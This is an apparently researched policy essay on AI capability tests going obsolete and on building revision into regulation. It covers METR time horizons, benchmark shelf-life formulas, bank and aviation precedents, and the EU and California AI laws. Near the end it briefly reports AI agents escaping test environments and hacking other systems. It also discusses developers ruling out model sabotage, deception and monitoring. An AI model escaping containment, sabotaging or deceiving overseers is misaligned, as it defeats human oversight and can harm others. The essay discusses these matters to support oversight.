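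The Commission did well to make banks report results under the new method before those results affected their capital. This trial period exposed a problem with the reform's test of whether a trading desk's risk model matches its actual profits and losses. Desks that fail the test must use a cruder method, which often requires more capital, and several had trouble passing even though their models may have been sound. The Commission decided to use the test only for monitoring until the end of 2029. Basel's members could have found this fault before 2016 by trying the test on models whose quality they already knew.

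Delay also made the reform harder to adopt. Banks must hold extra capital against risks for which they have too few recorded prices. Because few banks use the new models, data companies have had little reason to collect those prices, so the extra capital requirement is larger than the reform's designers expected. Banks can cite this as a reason for more delay.

Canada and Japan already apply the reform. Britain plans to introduce the standard method in 2027 and banks' own models in 2028. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 with no start date. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that banks' risk teams would struggle to get money for the work without a date. In the EU, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) found in October that the June relief had done little to encourage banks to use their own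 models.

The EU's rules are still changing. A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority asked supervisors not to prioritise enforcing the reform's new boundary between trading and other assets, so that banks would not have to run two boundaries at once. The Commission plans to propose legislation in early 2027. On 3 December, Wilkes's *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (2026) reported that the Commission was still settling the details.

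Each government has a reason to wait, because if it adopts the rules first, its banks will need more capital than their foreign rivals. A fixed start date did not solve this. Basel's members could agree that the rules start everywhere a year after countries with, say, 70 per cent of global trading have passed them. No government would then have to apply the rules before the others. Nobody has tried this, and a country could still break its promise.

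### Retiring the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool

US bank regulators had an easier time with their Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, a voluntary questionnaire that banks had used since June 2015 to rate their own risks and defences. The OCC's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that on 29 August 2024 the regulators announced they would withdraw it a year later. The *CAT Sunset Statement* from the FFIEC, the council that coordinates federal and state bank regulators, called the tool's basic controls sound but said the council had decided not to update it to reflect newer government and industry resources.

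The council named several alternatives, including a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two tools from outside government. Three weeks later, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) advised banks on switching. A year was long enough for a bank to complete both the old questionnaire and a new one and compare the results.

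At the handover, one of the alternatives, a set of goals for financial firms from the US cybersecurity agency, did not exist yet. The council endorsed no particular tool, so banks could choose different ones and produce results that supervisors could not easily compare. This did little harm, because the questionnaire was voluntary and examiners had their own procedures. If regulators retired a compulsory test this way, they could not rank banks until everyone had settled on a successor.

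### New tests for AI models

AI evaluators replace tests much more often. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models scored above 90 per cent on popular exams by 2025. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, replaced them. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

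The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, then had experts review them. This made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong official answers. If models solve 80 per cent of the other 950, 190 of those remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent before expert review.

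Reviewers did not catch all of the flawed questions. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published evidence contradicted 29 per cent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Scale AI had described a different check, which used AI search tools to find questions that a web search could answer. It removed those whose answers were easy to find and replaced some from a reserve pool. In February 2026 a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published its own verification and revision of the exam, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

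The original makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original as a "legacy" test (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). There appears to be no detailed public account of how the makers chose the questions or checked the answers. They could settle most doubts by having two experts answer a random sample without seeing the answer key, then publishing how often the experts agreed with each other and with the key.

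Google DeepMind took another approach in November 2026. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy questions in families of four and measured how consistently models answered them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of individual answers right, but averaged 85.8 per cent when only consistent success across a family counted.

A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). If it always failed the same few families of questions, its score would stay near 97 per cent. The lower scores suggest that much of the remaining error is unpredictable, which an overseer needs to know about a system that people use millions of times a day. Evaluators can apply this stricter scoring to other tests that models have nearly mastered. But 73 per cent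 of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, so the total score is a weaker measure of reliability with text.

### Testing only for the last failure

A replacement test should be able to catch variations of the fault that prompted it. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA used unpredictable drives, which could expose any software that cleaned up the exhaust only during tests. If regulators had only started turning the steering wheel during laboratory tests, the next manufacturer could have used a different signal to recognize a test.

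Humanity's Last Exam had a milder form of this problem. It fixed the fault of earlier exams, which had become too easy, but introduced another, because few people can check the answer to a very hard question. Before adopting a new test, an overseer should pay a separate team to get a bad product through it by any means they can find. The team's successes show what still needs fixing.

### Letting the assessed firms write the test

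Google DeepMind wrote an exam for its own models as well as its rivals'. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that a rival's model came first, which is mildly reassuring. A firm can still favour itself by choosing which abilities to test, and it may never publish an exam on which its models do badly.

Firms can also weaken a test by commenting on it. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) argued that the Fed's proposal to invite comments on the models in its annual stress tests could have this effect. He expected banks to object where a model overstated their risks and stay silent where it understated them. Suppose a model has ten errors of each kind. If the Fed corrects only the ten that banks report, each correction is right, but the model then understates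 risk overall.

Firms should still have a role, because they know their products best. They can supply data and report errors, as long as the overseer decides what counts as a pass and pays someone to look for errors that firms have no reason to mention.

### Publishing too much of the test

Barr also warned that banks would use the published models to find assets whose risk the Fed underestimates and buy more of them, and that they could make their accounts look safer just for the test. He pointed out that the Fed could not take the details back once it had published them. Supporters reasonably argued, in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), that openness would give people confidence that the test was fair and bring in comments that improved the models. Fairness matters more in this test than in an AI exam because the results determine how much capital a bank must hold.

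The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. Averaging makes requirements steadier but slows the response to a sudden change. If a new risk raises a bank's projected losses from 3 to 5 per cent of its assets, the average is only 4 per cent in the first year.

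Consultation had already caused one delay. In February the Fed proposed keeping banks' existing capital buffers while the public commented on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

An overseer can publish a test's purpose, scoring rules and error rates without publishing the test itself. Kelly and colleagues released about 20 per cent of their questions, enough for outsiders to judge what kind of test it is. If a firm appeals a result that has legal consequences, an independent panel could examine the unpublished questions. The overseer could also publish old questions once it no longer uses them.

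## Calculating how long an AI test will last

An evaluator who waits to build a new test until models pass nearly every task on the current one will have no working test in the meantime. To start in time, the evaluator has to estimate how long the current test's headroom will last. Headroom is the gap between what models can do now and the hardest thing the test can measure, so the estimate requires a scale that covers both. METR's time horizon is the best-known such scale.

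### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the work takes people, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For tasks without reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

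*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any β.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

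In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. It added Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In March it corrected a modelling mistake that had made its estimates of recent models' horizons too high. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows the corrected figures for Opus 4.6 and the January figures for the other models.

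| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

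The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed the results were "extremely noisy". In November METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

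Estimates of the horizon's doubling time have also changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about seven months since 2019. With the larger set, METR estimated 131 days (interval: 107 to 161 days) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure was about 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the numbers

METR's 228 tasks included only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) examined these weaknesses in March and concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It also found that about a fifth of the estimated task lengths were probably wrong by more than a factor of four.

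The fitted curve can also mislead. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened its curve and pushed the 50 per cent point towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. These findings are compatible because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate.

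Even with accurate times, the tasks would represent only some kinds of work. They are self-contained and computers can score them, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of earlier work. METR also times people who are new to the task, and they probably take longer than an employee who knows the project.

### The shelf-life formula

Suppose the horizon is *H*now today and doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it will be *H*now × 2^(*t*/*d*). The test runs out of headroom when this reaches *H*max, the longest task it can measure reliably. Solving for *t* gives the test's shelf life, *T*:

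*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*max / *H*now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, and each doubling takes *d* months. Because the formula uses only the ratio of the two task lengths, an error that stretches every task length by the same factor cancels out. An error that affects only the longest tasks changes the result, and those tasks have the fewest human timings.

In an invented example, the doubling time is four months, the test can measure tasks of up to 32 hours, and the best model's horizon is eight hours. The ratio of 32 to 8 is 4, which is two doublings, so the test will last eight months. If a replacement takes six months to build, work has to start within two months.

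Now suppose a new model arrives tomorrow with a horizon of 16 hours. One doubling remains, so the test has four months left. Even if the evaluator starts building a replacement at once, interim controls will have to cover two months without a working test. If the same jump comes two months later, on the last safe starting date, the test will have two months left and the gap will be four months. An evaluator should therefore start well before the last safe date.

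Doubling a test's maximum task length extends its life by only one doubling time, or four months. A replacement introduced in month eight that has to last a year must include tasks of 8 × 2^(20/4) = 256 hours, eight times the old maximum.

### A check against METR's own test

METR's records allow a rough check of the formula. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February and, after the March correction, put its horizon at 12 hours. With an *H*max of 16 hours and a doubling time of 131 days, the formula gives a shelf life of 54 days from 20 February, which ends in mid-April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April, and METR added an early result for it on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

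The match is close, but it relies on hindsight, because METR corrected the horizon in March and published the 16-hour maximum only when the test was already failing. An evaluator might have set the maximum at 30 hours because no task was longer, and the same calculation would then have put the test's end in mid-August. *H*max should therefore be the longest task length at which the test still has enough tasks to give a stable result, which may be far shorter than its longest task.

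METR did not release the longer tasks until 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For more than six months, METR's public measure could not give a reliable horizon for the strongest models. METR had anticipated the problem, since it was already prioritizing harder evaluations in January.

### If growth is not steady

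The table repeats the invented example with METR's three estimates of the doubling time and the figure Faisal reported. As before, the test has two doublings left and a replacement takes six months.

| Doubling time | Shelf life | Latest start | Gap if one doubling arrives at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 12.9 months | In 6.9 months | None |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 8.6 months | In 2.6 months | 1.7 months |
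| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 7.2 months | In 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 5.8 months | Already too late | 3.1 months |

Going by the longest doubling time, an evaluator could wait more than half a year, but going by the shortest, the evaluator is already late. Planning with the shortest is safer. If growth turns out slower, the evaluator will have a finished test a few months early, which is a much smaller problem than having no test.

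The doubling time can also change while staff are building a test. Suppose progress in the first example doubles in speed after two months. The remaining one and a half doublings then take three months instead of six, and an evaluator who has just started building faces a three-month gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of that acceleration. This finding uses a different index from the time horizon, but it is a strong reason not to assume a constant *d*.

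The same proportional increase in task length may not always be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through the easy stretch between about 2023 and 2025, so a doubling time estimated from data that includes those years may overstate the speed of progress on longer tasks. This effect is opposite to Anthropic's acceleration, and nobody yet knows which is larger.

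### One scale for many dangers

METR's time horizon covers mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a schedule based on coding can be badly wrong for biology or persuasion.

The differences are already large within AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in several capability measures since 2024 may not extend to work whose results are hard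 to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case against relying on the chart. He compared extrapolated METR horizons, at 80 per cent success, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months, so the choice of scale can matter more than anything else in the formula.

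Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt forecasts of when AI will do a whole researcher's job. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so attacking software resembles METR's tasks more than choosing a research direction does. An evaluator should calculate how long the tests for each danger will last, using tests that resemble that danger, and schedule their replacements accordingly.

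The 50 per cent mark is also too high for some decisions. In the invented example, with β equal to 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon already succeeds on 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. If an overseer has to rule out even a 10 per cent success rate on such tasks, the test stopped providing that assurance nearly five months ago, when the horizon passed about 3.6 hours, even though it can still measure capability for another eight months.

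### Why harder tests take longer to build

The example keeps the building time at six months, but longer tasks take longer to prepare. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate. If three people each attempt twenty 32-hour tasks, the timing alone takes 1,920 hours, or about one person's working year. With 256-hour tasks, it would take eight times as many hours. Hiring more people would shorten the work, but a single attempt at a 256-hour task would still take more than six working weeks.

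METR's releases give a rough idea of how long a test takes to build. About ten months passed between its original test and the enlarged set, and nearly ten more before the November update. METR was doing other work in those months, and some of the tasks it added in January already existed and only had to pass quality checks. Even so, an evaluator who plans on six months should have a reason to expect to work faster than METR did. If the replacement in the first example takes ten months to build, work on it should have started two months ago.

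Very long tasks are also hard to turn into tests because most depend on other people or on outside information. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggested training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, so that evaluators wouldn't have to time people. This could save months, but evaluators would first have to check the judges' estimates against long tasks that people had completed. In January, METR had only five such tasks of eight hours or more.

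### Reserve tests

The best protection against a sudden jump is a harder test that is already finished. In the invented example, a reserve test with a maximum of 128 hours would add two doublings, or eight months, as soon as the evaluator started using it. Staff should time people on its tasks and try it on a few models before they need to rely on its results.

The tasks should stay private. About 85 per cent of METR's tasks are, and when METR left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model was good at a handful of optimisation problems among them. If all the tasks are private, the evaluator doesn't need to work out whether training on them raised the score. But running a test can also expose its tasks, so METR uses only hosts that keep no data when it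 tests open-weight models on private tasks.

### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold is a level of capability, set below the dangerous one, at which the evaluator has to act. The shelf-life formula can show how far below it should be. If a dangerous model is one with a horizon of *H*danger, a replacement takes *B* months to build, and the evaluator wants to be able to absorb a jump of *j* doublings, the warning level is:

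*H*warning = *H*danger / 2^(*B*/*d* + *j*)

If the dangerous level is 32 hours, the test takes six months to build and the doubling time is four months, the warning level is about 11 hours with no allowance for a jump. Allowing for a jump of one doubling lowers it to about 5.7 hours. The best model in the example is already at eight hours, so with that allowance, work should have started two months ago.

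Because the horizon is uncertain, the evaluator should compare the warning level with the upper part of the confidence interval. This will cause some false alarms, but an alarm only requires the evaluator to start building a test it will need anyway.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's speed threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its investigation of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it. A change in speed becomes clear only after several months of data, so without the words "or expects", the warning would come after much of the acceleration had already happened.

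### Retests and recorded forecasts

If an evaluator tests models every four months, a jump the day after a test can go unnoticed for four months, half the shelf life in the example. The schedule should therefore depend on capability as well as time. An evaluator could run the full test every two months, or sooner if a quick check suggests that the horizon has grown by half a doubling. The quick check might use 30 tasks near the top of the range. It would be less precise than METR's full evaluation, which takes about 1,000 runs, but it only has to show whether a full test is due.

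Evaluators should also record a forecast with a range before each release, because almost any result can seem predictable afterwards. On 14 January Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. If a working week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra had reached the top of her range by November, although METR measured it with new tasks.

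One result outside the range can be noise, but two in a row in the same direction are a good reason to shorten the assumed doubling time and recalculate the schedule. An evaluator who has written down a range can set this rule in advance, before anyone has a result to defend.

### Evidence other than tests

An evaluator needs some evidence that will still be useful when the test becomes too easy to measure further progress. METR (2025) planned to base its risk assessments on real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from companies, as well as capability evaluations.

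Evaluators with access to a company can see how much AI is changing its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence that no outside test could have produced. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

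Experiments with people are easier for outsiders to check. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measure still works once a model can do every task in an ordinary test, as long as the script can still be made faster. But the pilot covered only one task, and each new comparison needs a new group of people who are free for a working day.

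## Writing revision into laws and safety frameworks

An evaluator may know that a test will be obsolete in eight months and still be unable to replace it, because a law or company policy names the test or its threshold. Some regulators have avoided this by including a way to revise their rules when they first wrote them.

### Standards for one novel design

Under section 21.16 of the US aviation regulations, the FAA writes special conditions when its standards don't cover a "novel or unusual design feature" of an aircraft or engine. These conditions apply only to that design and must make it as safe as the ordinary rules would.

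In June 2019, the company magniX applied to the FAA for approval of two electric aircraft engines. The FAA had written its engine rules for engines that burn fuel, so the rules did not cover hazards such as high-voltage faults. It proposed special conditions in November 2020 and issued the final version in September 2021, 27 months after the application. That is quick for a regulation, but an AI capability that doubles every four months would double nearly seven times in that period.

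The best feature of special conditions is that the FAA doesn't approve the engine until the conditions exist and the engine meets them. By contrast, when US bank regulators left generative AI out of their model-risk guidance, banks could go on using it with no specific standard. Special conditions still cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and the 787's battery caught fire even though nine special conditions applied to it.

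### Changes approved in advance

Medical software can change after approval, for example when its maker retrains it on new scans. A significant change normally needs a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan should include a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their risks. The maker can release any change that stays within the plan without a new application. An early example is Caption Health's software, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 to guide medical staff without specialist training in taking ultrasound images of the heart.

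These plans work because the FDA and the maker agree on the test before either knows the result. Suppose a plan allows a new version only if that version detects at least 90 per cent of the diseased hearts in a fixed set of scans. A maker whose version detects 88 per cent can't argue that 88 is close enough.

A plan would be more useful for changing the test than for approving a model after a capability jump, because it can't cover an ability that nobody expected. An AI law could name a reserve test and the score on the current test at which the reserve takes over. Legislators would approve both at the start and wouldn't need another vote when the first test saturates.

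### Retirement dates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's encryption standards, has learned to set dates for retiring them. Its predecessor adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977 and promised to review it every five years. Computers became faster, but the agency kept renewing the standard. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST renewed the standard again in 1999, though it allowed the basic version only in older systems, and didn't withdraw the standard until 2005.

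In 2019, NIST published a schedule for retiring Triple DES, the successor to DES. It discouraged new uses immediately and prohibited encryption with Triple DES after 2023. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed a similar schedule for today's main public-key methods, which a large quantum computer could break. It would discourage the weaker key sizes after 2030 and prohibit all of these methods after 2035.

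The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for when to start such a change. If data must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, users have to begin *x* + *y* years before attackers can break the old encryption. If the data must stay secret for ten years and the replacement takes five, they have to start 15 years ahead. The latest start date for a new AI test likewise has to be based on how long the replacement takes.

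With a retirement date, anyone who wants to keep the old standard also has to argue for an extension, whereas at each five-year review somebody had to argue for dropping it. But an attack can come before the date, so the schedule also needs a trigger for retiring the standard early.

### How rarely regulators plan to learn

Few regulators have built revision into their programmes. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), by Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen, examined about 30 US environmental, health and safety programmes. Only about five both revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and worked to produce that knowledge.

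One example is the US limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air-quality standards every five years with advice from independent scientists. The EPA finished reviews of the particle standard in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, with gaps of six to ten years, and it finished the 1997 review under a court order. Even one of the best programmes therefore averaged about eight years between reviews instead of the required five.

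The deadline still helped, because it gave campaigners grounds to sue. The 1997 review also led to a large federal research programme on particles, and other scientists reanalysed the most important health study. A duty to review is much more useful when people outside the agency can enforce it and someone pays for new evidence. AI laws that require only a periodic report provide neither outside enforcement nor research funding.

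### What happens when rules expire

Legislators can force a decision on a rule by making it expire unless they renew it, but US states have had mixed results with this approach. By the early 1980s, 36 states had passed "sunset" laws that abolished agencies on set dates unless the legislature acted. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures.

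Legislatures can also make temporary provisions permanent. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two.

The opposite failure is for a law to expire when hardly anyone wants it to. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a security programme for about 3,200 chemical plants that the government considered high-risk. Inspectors lost their power to enter the plants, although nobody had shown that the danger was over.

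Legislators should therefore choose carefully what happens if nobody acts. For an AI test, the law could require developers to treat their models as above the danger threshold if the regulator has neither confirmed nor replaced the test by a certain date. A missed deadline would bring more protection, and developers would have a reason to want a new test, as airlines did while the 737 MAX was grounded. Developers would also have a reason to want an easy test, so the regulator would still need to check it on known cases.

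### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have extra safety duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, far below the threshold.

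In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) criticised the idea behind such thresholds. He wrote that lawmakers in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed that ability comes from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He thought this approach might be "hitting a wall" as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining instead sped up remarkably in 2026, but he was right that ability also comes from elsewhere, and a threshold based on training alone misses some of it.

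The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It must first draft the act and consult experts. After adoption, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, so the change is likely to take most of a year. The Commission can act faster by designating a single model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This works better for a sudden jump because the designation is based on what the model can do.

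The details of testing are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also revise a framework sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy has been "materially undermined". A saturated test should count as reasonable grounds, but the developer makes that judgement first. For their most capable models, signatories must generally send the EU's AI Office an updated safety report every six months.

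Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could include such tests. If they are right, the EU can do very little about accidents during testing, even though it can act quickly on models that people use.

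EU legislators have also shown that they can postpone a duty quickly. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

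The Commission first proposed that the duties begin a set time after the standards were ready, with those two dates as a backstop. The final law has only the dates. Companies can plan around a date more easily, but they may have to comply in 2027 without finished standards, and if the standards come early, the public waits longer than necessary for the duties to begin. The original proposal was closer to a proper exit condition. One flaw was that companies help write the standards and could have delayed their own duties by working slowly, though the backstop would have limited that delay.

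### California and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

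The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. These are good criteria for any threshold. But the department can only recommend changes, so any change needs a vote in the legislature, which may take a year or more. The department must review whom the law covers, but it has no duty to check whether the companies' tests still work.

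President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. One METR measurement takes one to two weeks, so 30 days is long enough to run an existing test but far too short to build a new one if the model exceeds the old test's range.

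| Rule | Who can change or apply it | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Three to six months after adoption | Progress in hardware and algorithms |
| EU designation of one model | Commission | Case by case | The model's abilities and reach, or a warning from scientists |
| EU high-risk duties | Parliament and member states | About eight months in 2025–26 | Late technical standards |
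| SB 53 definitions | California's legislature | Yearly recommendations, then a vote | Technical developments, advice and ease of verification |
| US access before release | President and federal agencies | Immediately | Not public |

The federal government can act fastest, but it also explains its decisions the least. In June, for example, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models by letter. The review framework was still secret in early November, when The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have changed it.

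### When developers can't rule a danger out

Most of these laws rely on frontier safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, that 11 other companies followed, and that the frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a framework doesn't specify what to do when a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the law that relies on it may not either.

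Anthropic reached that point in February 2026. The version of its safety framework then in force required the company to write a case if a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added in its revision log that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage. This was sensible because the company did the work that the threshold would have required without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed it.

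Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July was still current on 2 December. Under this version, a developer whose models might carry out sabotage "should make a strong argument" that the models won't do so in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. At first the argument can rest mostly on what the models cannot do. "As risk becomes harder to rule out", it will probably need other support, such as limits on what the models can reach inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

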